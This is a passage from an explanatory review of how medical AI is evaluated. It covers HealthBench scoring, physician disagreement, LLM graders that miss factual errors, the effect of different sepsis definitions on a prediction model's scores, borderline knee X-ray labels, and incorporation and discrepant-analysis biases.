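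Over 11 months, 262 physicians contributed to the benchmark (*Health-SCORE*, 2026). They wrote 48,562 criteria. The median number per conversation is 11 (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not work against viruses, and −8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

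The score for one conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and another worth −8 for giving dangerous advice. An answer that meets the first two and gives the dangerous advice scores (7 + 5 − 8)/15 = 27%. Without that advice it would score 80%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the last step, which averages the scores over all conversations and counts a negative average as zero.

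Short answers score poorly under this rule. Agnoli and colleagues applied the criteria to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which averaged 283 words. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. A higher score can also reflect longer answers rather than better ones. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, raised one model's score from 39.9 to 43.5 while doubling the length of its answers. With an adjustment for length, the training lowered the score by 3.3 points.

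### How often the physicians disagree

OpenAI uses another of its models, GPT-4.1, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. To check this grader, the company collected physicians' judgements on a sample of answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The cases use only 34 criteria, all shared by many conversations, so they do not show how well physicians agree about the thousands of criteria specific to one conversation.

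The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and agreed in 77.5%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders who did so at random would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas counted each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted the model

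verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's ease + remainder.

The variance of the verdicts measures how much they differ from one another, and the model divides it among the last three terms.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row means that few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Removing the verdicts of the seven most extreme graders changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so selecting graders more carefully would not help much. The second row means that some criteria are easier to meet than others. But physicians do not necessarily disagree about a criterion that answers often fail, and the choice of criterion explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagree.

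Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remainder to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. That overstates the disagreement, because the model has no term for the quality of the answer. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another does not, the difference still goes into the remainder. The split rate can be used to roughly separate disagreement from differences between answers. Two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, so the variance within cases is 0.225/2 = 0.11, or 0.108 after subtracting the part due to physicians' leniency. Disagreement over particular cases therefore makes up about 60% of all the variation, and differences between answers about 22%.

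### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For some conversations, physicians had separately agreed on tags that showed whether the question lacked information or had no settled answer in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these tags in 8,526 cases.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
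| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context multiplied the odds that physicians would disagree by 2.55 (0.28/0.72 against 0.132/0.868). Medical ambiguity multiplied them by 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer acknowledges uncertainty even when they disagree on the underlying question. But if a patient leaves out her age or her other medicines, each physician may imagine a different patient and judge the answer accordingly.

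Benchmark designers can add missing context, but the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. Medical specialty explained hardly any of it, and a model using features such as answer length predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58.

The small number of graders per case limits all of these results. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. As with small panels of radiologists, the data don't show whether a disagreement comes from a careless slip or from a question that divides the profession. Nobody graded the same case twice, so physicians' inconsistency with themselves was not measured. It could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread slides of borderline breast lesions repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

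### The case for a model as grader

Physicians cannot recheck 48,562 criteria for every new model. If a grading model agrees with a physician as often as a second physician does, replacing the physician with the model seems to lose nothing. This is the interchangeability test from the previous section, applied to graders.

OpenAI found that agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as agreement between physicians. Later comparisons slightly favour the model. Agnoli and colleagues rechecked GPT-4.1, and *MeditronFO* tested Google's Gemma 4 on the same HealthBench data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) validated graders for their own benchmarks. Three of these four later studies used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not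 met" and so gives the rarer verdict equal weight.

| Grader tested by | Measure | Grader against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Macro F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| Wu and colleagues | Kappa | 0.804 | 0.784 |

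### Factual errors that the grader passes

An average can hide poor performance on the most important verdicts. In *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) tabulated the 5,105 HealthBench cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| | Both physicians: no error | Physicians split | Both physicians: error |
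|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1: no error** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1: error** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician's verdict 79% of the time, and a second physician agrees 75% of the time, so the model passes the test. But GPT-4.1 reported no error in 246 of the 451 answers in which both physicians found one. When one physician reports an error, the second also reports one 42% of the time, and GPT-4.1 does so 29% of the time. The model's overall agreement is higher because it reports no error in more answers (88%, against 79% for the physicians), and physicians report no error in most answers.

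Other graders show a similar weakness. The grader in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* scored higher than the physicians on average but lower at detecting critical errors (0.906 against 0.930), though chance could explain that gap. In *MeditronFO*, clinicians and a Gemma judge chose the safer of two answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 between clinicians and 0.20 between the judge and a clinician. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a grader separately on each criterion, which would have exposed the problem in HealthBench.

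### When the grader and the physicians share a mistake

Kaul and Khurshid also object that agreement does not establish accuracy. GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 3,380 of the 5,105 cases. If those shared verdicts are correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66%, if it is wrong in every other case, to 100%, if it is right in all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could even be below 66%, because all three graders may have made the same mistake in some of the 3,380 cases.

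Such mistakes are plausible because physicians and models rely on the same texts. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for questions from health workers, and traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. In studies of medical practice, doctors followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some departures from guidelines are due to ignorance or outdated training, but others may be sensible exceptions.

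One of their examples concerns an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her physician recognised that diltiazem, a heart drug, was causing the swelling and that furosemide, which she took for the swelling, was lowering her potassium. The physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide and described its plan as following guidelines. If a physician and a model had both graded that plan against the guidelines, they might both have approved it, though this is only one patient.

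*GAPS* (2025) makes nearly the opposite criticism of HealthBench, that its criteria have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Both criticisms can be true, because a criterion can repeat a guideline's recommendation without recording whether large trials or a committee's opinion supported it.

Models may also share mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a grader can inflate the scores of a model from the same family, because the two have similar training data and gaps in knowledge. Wu and colleagues found indirect support for this. When models reviewed one another's advice, teams of models from different companies made fewer harmful errors than teams from a single company. But Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found no systematic preference for a judge's own answers on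 the four tasks they checked.

### Different graders, different scores

Graders that agree with physicians more closely than physicians agree with each other can still produce very different scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4 both met that standard. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as grader. *MeditronFO* ran the same model at the same setting and got 59.9 with Gemma 4 and 69.3 with a model from the Qwen family. The comparison with physicians covered only the 34 shared criteria, so it missed the difference. Gemma 4 is stricter than GPT-4.1 on those criteria and more lenient on the ones specific to each conversation.

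Model rankings vary less than scores when the judge changes. *MedPsy* (2026) graded its models with three different judges, and the models' order stayed the same although their scores shifted. A HealthBench score is therefore useful for comparing models graded by the same judge, but a hospital cannot take a score of 60% to mean that 60% of a model's advice is good.

Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with physicians as judges of answers to five sets of clinical cases. On one set, the physicians gave an average score of 74%, Gemini 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. No model was strict on every set. Claude's scores, for example, were 17 points below the physicians' on published diagnostic puzzles but 4 points above them on emergency cases. Training a smaller model on at most a few dozen physician-scored cases per task brought it close to the physicians' level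 of agreement. The researchers note that such a judge inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians who scored its training cases.

### Evaluations that use diagnoses, harm ratings and real consultations

Some researchers check a model's answers against something other than a grader's opinion. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. At a Boston clinic, 100 people with urgent but not emergency complaints talked to it before their appointments. The study treated the diagnosis in each patient's chart eight weeks later as correct. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

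A diagnosis in a patient's chart may be a best guess that no test confirmed. The clinicians in this study received AMIE's list before the visit, so the list could have influenced the diagnosis the researchers used to score it. The researchers also relied on opinion to assess treatment plans. Three evaluators, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, rated its plans and the clinicians' as similar in overall quality, but judged the clinicians' more practical and cost-effective.

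Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, uses physicians' harm ratings. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more counts as an error, as does recommending one rated 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

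The models' advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these omissions may not be real, because the grading software often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The ratings measure the harm specialists expect, not harm that patients experienced. The list of actions came from eight language models, so it may lack a useful step that none of them proposed.

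Even when the diagnosis is known, graders must decide what counts as a match. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult published cases. The correct diagnosis was among its ten suggestions in 42% of cases, among its top three in 14%, and its first choice in 12%. Accepting a match anywhere in a long list can thus give a model credit before it has seen most of the evidence. GPT-5 also earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five questions about patient management within the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so generic good advice may earn many of the points on such questions.

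Evaluations of treatment advice seldom use patients' outcomes as the standard. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 treatment-related studies of language models, drawn from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations. Of these 789, 702 used a guideline or human opinion as the standard. Only 16 of the 4,609 provided a reusable test of treatment advice with patients' actual outcomes as the standard.

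## Conditions with several definitions or no sharp boundary

Two doctors who apply the same definition may disagree about a patient because they see different things, a problem that panels of readers try to solve. They may also disagree because they apply different definitions. Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure triggered by infection, has several official definitions and no blood test or scan that could replace them. A hospital can correctly apply each definition to the same records and get different lists of patients. Other diseases shade gradually into health, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

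### Three definitions of sepsis

US hospitals use three definitions of sepsis that software can apply to electronic records. Sepsis-3, which an international group of experts published in 2016, is the usual choice for research and for training AI. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. The federal agency that runs Medicare uses its own definition, SEP-1, to measure the quality of hospitals' care. SEP-1 requires organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation from an older definition, such as fever or a fast heartbeat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases consistently across the country. It requires organ failure and several days of antibiotics, which excludes patients treated briefly for a suspected infection that they turned out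 not to have.

Each definition also places the onset of sepsis at a different time. This matters for an AI meant to give early warning, because only warnings before onset count as successes. The table shows how *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) sets the time of onset under each definition.

| Definition | Written for | The clock starts at | Median time after arrival |
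|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and clinical care | The culture or the antibiotics, whichever comes first | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Two signs of inflammation with organ failure | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | The earliest of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ failure | 1.7 hours |

For SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care, disagreement between doctors overlaps with differences between definitions. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, the official measure requires a complex chart review and some subjective judgement, so two reviewers can reach different answers. Dutta and colleagues used a computer-calculated version, which always gives the same answer for the same chart but differs slightly from the official measure.

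### One model, three scores

Dutta and colleagues tested a model from Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, trained it on about 250,000 of its own past hospital visits, using Sepsis-3 for the labels. From March to August 2024, the model gave every adult patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians never saw the scores during this **silent evaluation**. The researchers then evaluated the scores from the same 198,494 visits against each definition of sepsis.

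| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Septic patients who died in hospital | 14.2% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| AUROC, all visits | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
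| Median warning time at that threshold | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model had the highest AUROC for SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. The most likely reason is that SEP-1 picks out sicker patients, who are easier to tell apart from everyone else; more than a fifth of them died. SEP-1 also relies on vital signs and laboratory results, which are among the model's inputs. It sets the onset of sepsis late, so the model has more data on each patient before it has to make a prediction.

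At the other extreme is the Adult Sepsis Event. For half of the patients who met this definition, the clock had started within 1.7 hours of arrival, when the model had scored them about seven times. The analysis compares each septic patient's highest score before the clock started with each other patient's highest score over the whole stay. A patient who stays four days without sepsis gets nearly 400 scores, any of which could be high by chance. This probably explains part of the low AUROC.

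The ranking changes for *precision*, or positive predictive value. Sepsis-3 has the largest area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, but most of its lead comes from prevalence. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model had a sensitivity of 82% and wrongly flagged 19% of patients without sepsis, which gave a positive predictive value of 11.4%. If sepsis were as rare as it is under SEP-1, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give 4.9%. Getting back to 11.4% would require a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

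A model that guessed at random would have an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the prevalence. The tested model's area was about 8 times the prevalence for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, so SEP-1 ranks first again by this measure. The paper's abstract says that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of precision and calibration but not of AUROC.

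At least 3,466 visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1, so an alert for any of those patients would be correct under Sepsis-3 and a false alarm under SEP-1. A broader definition raises precision by reclassifying false alarms, with no change in what the model did. Meeting either definition doesn't show that an alert was worth a doctor's time.

The AUROC for all visits is also easy to misread. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to classify, so they raise the AUROC under every definition. Among emergency patients who were admitted, for whom a warning would be most useful, the AUROC was 10 to 16 points lower, and the gap between the definitions with the highest and lowest AUROC grew from 9 points to 15.

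### When does sepsis begin?

Even researchers who use Sepsis-3 disagree about when sepsis begins. The definition requires a suspected infection and organ failure, but it doesn't specify whether sepsis begins at the suspicion, at the organ failure or at whichever comes first. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) applied all three start times to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained three types of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead and measured the AUROC of each.

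| Sepsis begins when | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors suspect an infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| The organs deteriorate | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Either happens | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Changing the starting time moved a model's AUROC by up to 6 points, while the three models differed by at most 5 points under any one starting time. Decision trees did best for all of the starting times. But if one paper had reported the trees with the last starting time (0.829) and another had reported the survival model with the first (0.844), a reader comparing the papers would have wrongly concluded that the survival model was better.

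Much of this effect came from which patients were excluded. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and an earlier starting time puts more patients in that group. When they excluded the same patients under all three starting times, each model's AUROC varied by only 1 to 2 points, and the choice of model made a larger difference, about 5 points. A definition can therefore change a result by changing who is in the study, even if no one's diagnosis changes.

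In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same Epic model in four other US health systems, also under Sepsis-3, and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. They counted sepsis as starting when a patient first met all the criteria, whereas Dutta and colleagues counted it from the culture or the antibiotics. They also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Because of these differences, the two studies can't show whether the model works better at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC was 0.89, than in Michigan, where Wong and colleagues found 0.82.

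A study must also decide what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two results for the Epic model on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis, and 0.62 counting every score separately.

Doctors may not want a warning timed to any of these definitions of onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An AI that gave 3.4 hours' warning, the median at Mass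 General Brigham, would score well under Sepsis-3, but its alert would come more than three hours after the average time these clinicians chose.

The comparison is rough. At Mass General Brigham, half of the Sepsis-3 patients reached onset within 4.1 hours of arrival, so nobody there could have treated them seven hours before onset, and the eight cases must have developed more slowly. All eight patients also had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how many patients without it the same clinicians would have treated just as early. Still, the survey gives a reason to doubt that Sepsis-3 onset is the right target for an alarm, whatever its merits for research.

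### X-rays between healthy and diseased

Knee arthritis has one standard grading scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, but no clear point at which it starts. Grade 0 is a normal joint, grade 1 is doubtful and grade 4 is severe disease. To train or score an AI that answers yes or no, researchers usually count grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased, which leaves grade 1 without a label.

Baltay and colleagues had high-school students read 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI. The researchers deliberately left out grade 1, the doubtful grade, so the public database's labels made 25 knees healthy and 25 diseased. Of the 25 labelled healthy, the new panel called 14 doubtful and 5 diseased. Of the 25 labelled diseased, it called 9 doubtful and none healthy.

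The researchers handled the 23 doubtful images in three ways and reported the results of each. The table adds the AI's own accuracy under each, calculated from their counts. The odds ratio compares the students' odds of a correct answer with and without the AI, so a ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

| Labels | Images scored | AI's sensitivity, specificity | Odds ratio for the AI's help | p-value |
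|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | 50 | 68%, 72% | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| New panel, doubtful images left out | 27 | 71%, 100% | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| New panel, doubtful counted as healthy | 50 | 71%, 69% | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| New panel, doubtful counted as diseased | 50 | 55%, 100% | 1.11 | 0.27 |

The AI's help was statistically significant with the database labels but not with the new labels, under any of the three rules. The change under the first rule is smaller than it sounds, because leaving out 23 images removes nearly half the data, and the confidence intervals for 1.23 and 1.16 overlap almost completely. A second test of the remaining 27 images, which compared each student's average scores, did find a significant benefit (p = 0.037). On those 27 images, the database labels also gave a small, non-significant benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.14.

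The result changed mainly because of how the doubtful images were handled. On those 23 images alone, scored against the database, the odds ratio was 1.37. After seeing the AI's output, the students changed 116 wrong answers to right and 26 right answers to wrong. But the AI had learned the database's labels for unclear cases in training, and it was steering the students towards them. When all 23 images are given the same label, whether healthy or diseased, many of those changes no longer count as improvements.

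The rule also determined what kind of harm the AI seemed to do. The researchers counted how often students accepted wrong advice. When doubtful knees were classed as healthy, 247 of the 354 mistakes were false alarms. When they were classed as diseased, there were 533 mistakes, all of them missed disease. A hospital worried about overtreatment and one worried about missed arthritis could therefore each find support in the same students' answers.

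The new panel is not necessarily more accurate than the database, because its readers often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades. Kappa was 0.38 on the simpler question of whether the knee was diseased, and 0.52 on the 27 images left after the researchers removed those the panel found hardest. The readers were within one grade of each other in 84% of cases, so they judged severity roughly alike but set different boundaries between grades. They also gave higher grades on average than the database did (1.43 against 1.22), and Baltay and colleagues accept that stricter grading could explain the changed labels as well as database errors could.

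The AI called 9 of the 23 doubtful knees diseased and 14 healthy, and these counts don't depend on any rule for scoring doubtful cases. Reporting them separately tells a doctor what to expect from the AI on borderline patients without treating its answers as right or wrong.

### Is a correct diagnosis only a convention?

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, draws a general conclusion from cases like these, using the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. Under the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria, a diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. Pathologists count them under a microscope, but plasma cells range continuously from normal to very abnormal, and experienced specialists classify the borderline ones differently.

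Some of the uncertainty at such a cut-off comes from chance. If 12% of a patient's marrow cells are abnormal plasma cells and a pathologist classifies 200 cells without error, the measured share will still fall below 10% about 16% of the time. Counting more cells would make this error less common.

Gitau's argument about what would remain after that borrows from Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 that scientific facts come out of communities with shared training, instruments and assumptions. On this view, two specialists who disagree about a borderline cell are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down, and neither is simply wrong. For Gitau, being correct means fitting a professional standard that the profession can revise, so an AI that agrees with the labels 94% of the time has matched the profession's current practice 94% of the time.

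In October 2025, for example, an updated score called SOFA-2 replaced the score that the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis had relied on since 2016. It changed how doctors grade all six organ systems. A patient on a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, now receives two points instead of three. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both scores to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infections in the US and the Netherlands. Both scores gave the same diagnosis for 89.6% of them. Another 3.5% had sepsis only by the old score and 6.8% only by the new one.

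An AI that reproduced every old label perfectly would have a sensitivity of 87% (33,701/38,804) and a specificity of 93% (33,165/35,811) when scored against the new labels, even though neither the software nor the patients had changed.

### Judging a definition by what happens to patients

Some definitions are arguably better than others, and patients' outcomes may show which. Someone who meets a good definition of sepsis should be in more danger than someone who doesn't, and should gain more from treatment. If so, an AI's agreement with the definition has value beyond conformity to a convention.

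Zhu and colleagues tested the first part. In intensive care, 15.6% of the patients with sepsis by both scores died, compared with 6.7% of those with sepsis by neither. Among the disputed patients, 9.2% of those identified only by the new score died, as did 8.3% of those identified only by the old score. Each score therefore identified a group with a higher death rate that the other missed, although in the Dutch data alone neither group's death rate was clearly higher than that of patients without sepsis. The death rates of the two disputed groups were too similar to show which score was right. The researchers advise using both scores until experts have validated new criteria.

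Death is also an imperfect standard for judging a definition of sepsis. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, the older SIRS criteria, which are based on signs of inflammation, had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 41% for death within 28 days among patients with suspected infections. A definition that identified only dying patients would have a much higher specificity but would be useless for early warning. Frail patients die more often whatever their illness, so a definition could also predict death well by selecting frail patients. The Adult Sepsis Event definition identifies heart or lung failure partly by the treatment a patient receives. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* points out that this favours patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment, so two equally ill people can receive different labels if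 doctors treat only one of them intensively.

Benefit from treatment is closer to what a doctor needs to know, since the purpose of a sepsis alarm is to get antibiotics to the patient sooner. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used two AI models to sort 34,087 patients by their likelihood of having sepsis and of going into shock. About 40% had only possible sepsis. Very few of them went on to develop it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. If a definition includes many such patients, an AI tested against it will be scored as correct for urgent alarms that help almost none of them. However, doctors chose when to give the antibiotics and presumably hurried for the patients who looked worst. Only a trial that assigns the timing at random could remove this bias.

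Gitau is right about the label, because whether a borderline patient "really" has sepsis may have no answer beyond the rule in force. But evidence can show whether the rule puts the boundary in a useful place, so the reply is right about the definition. For sepsis, the evidence so far distinguishes clearly ill patients from clearly well ones better than it distinguishes one official definition from another.

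### Scoring under every definition in use

Until that changes, an evaluation should score the AI under each definition that hospitals or researchers use. For sepsis, these include more than the three US definitions. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* uses a modified version of the definition that preceded Sepsis-3, with specialists confirming each case. *Activity and Outcomes of a Multidisciplinary Sepsis Unit* explains that a registry might keep such a definition after experts have replaced it because switching would make its figures from different years impossible to compare.

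The extra work is small, because software applies each definition to records that the study already has. The discipline lies in fixing the choices beforehand. With the results from Mass General Brigham in hand, a seller could advertise an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic could quote 0.85, and both would be reporting the same study accurately. Before seeing any results, researchers should write down the following:

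- the main definition, chosen for the AI's intended use, and the others they will report
- the event that starts the clock under each definition
- which patients they will exclude, with the same exclusions under every definition
- what they will do with indeterminate cases, including a separate count of how the AI classified them.

A bedside alarm and a national count can use different main definitions of sepsis. Weissman and colleagues recommend that developers predict outcomes that match the decisions clinicians make, which for sepsis would mean a target earlier than Sepsis-3 onset. A hospital that wants to improve its SEP-1 reports has good reason to look first at results under the SEP-1 definition, even if its doctors prefer another.

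Cohen and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the code that extracts the labels. Writing "we used Sepsis-3" is not enough, because all three of their starting times fit that definition. Their results suggest that the ranking of models is more likely to survive a change of definition than their scores are. The decision trees beat the other two models under every starting time, but no model kept the same AUROC. If two AI systems rank in the same order under all the definitions, a buyer can choose between them without deciding which definition is right. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the buyer wants the AI to find.

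## When the test or the treatment changes the recorded outcome

An AI's score can be unfair even when the disease is defined in advance. The AI's output may help decide a patient's label, or the AI may only be repeating suspicions that doctors have already recorded. Once a hospital acts on the AI's warnings, those actions also change what happens to patients, which can change their labels.

### When the AI helps to set its own label

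**Incorporation bias** is distortion caused by using the index test's result to help set the label. *Plasma cell-free DNA PCR for diagnosing mucormycosis* criticises a study of a blood test for a dangerous fungal infection. The test's sensitivity was 79% among patients with a proven infection, whose diagnosis did not depend on it, and 92% among those with a "probable" infection, a category whose criteria included its result. The groups may differ in other ways, but a test will rarely miss patients whose diagnosis was based partly on its result.

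The AI's own reading can also be counted in a panel's verdict. Ndiaye and colleagues compared commercial software with 11 veterinary radiologists on the X-rays of 50 dogs and cats. They labelled each finding normal or abnormal by taking the median opinion of the AI and the radiologists who had read that case, who numbered fewer than six on average. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on the study, calls this circular logic.

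When an AI's output helps determine the recorded diagnosis, its score is inflated most in close cases, where that output can decide the label. The same is true of a doctor scored against a panel that included them.

The radiologists' own votes also counted, so the AI may have gained little advantage over them, but the method overstates everyone's accuracy. The study also used disagreement among all the readers, including the AI, to classify findings as easy or difficult. If the AI misread an easy X-ray, its vote made that finding look more difficult than it was. Even with its own vote counted, the AI's sensitivity was only 69%. Its overall accuracy looked better because 84% of the findings were normal.

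Even when the AI's output is not part of the reference standard, it can influence the label if the people who set the label see it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias. For example, a positive result may prompt a reader to search the reference images more carefully. Once radiologists use the AI in their daily work, their routine reports become unsuitable as labels because the AI may have influenced what they wrote. The remedy, as with expert panels, is to hide the AI's output from whoever sets the labels.

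### Re-reading only the disagreements

Re-reading thousands of scans is expensive, so some researchers accept the label when the AI and the original report agree and re-read only the rest. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, using software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They ran it on CT scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch hospital, where radiologists had written their reports without its help.

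The AI and the report both found a clot in 633 patients and both found none in 2,588. The researchers treated these answers as correct without looking at the scans again. Two readers re-examined the other 95 scans, and a third settled any disagreement. By this standard 717 patients had a clot. The AI had missed 23 of them and the reports 60, so sensitivity was 96.8% for the AI and 91.6% for the reports.

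All the readers could see the AI's output. They upheld 60 of the 62 clots that only the AI had flagged, but 23 of the 32 that only the report had mentioned. (The published counts don't account for one of the 95 scans.) The AI's findings may have been more accurate than the reports', or its marks on the scans may have swayed the readers. Most of the upheld clots, 62 of 83, were in the smallest branches of the lung arteries. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues note that readers often disagree about small clots and that doctors tend to diagnose too many of them.

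Blinding the readers would not have fixed everything. Re-reading only the disagreements, known as *discrepant analysis*, is biased even when the re-reading is perfect, as the FDA's example showed. It can even reward guessing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors' reports find 160 of them and wrongly flag 40 healthy people. An AI flags one patient in five at random, so its true sensitivity is 20%. It disagrees with the reports on 320 patients, and perfect readers settle those cases. They find that 8 of the AI's extra flags are real cases and 32 of the reports' flags are false alarms, which gives the AI 40 more correct answers. Nobody checks the 8 healthy patients whom both flagged or the 32 ill patients whom both cleared, so the AI's errors on them count as correct answers. Its measured sensitivity rises to 48/176, or 27%.

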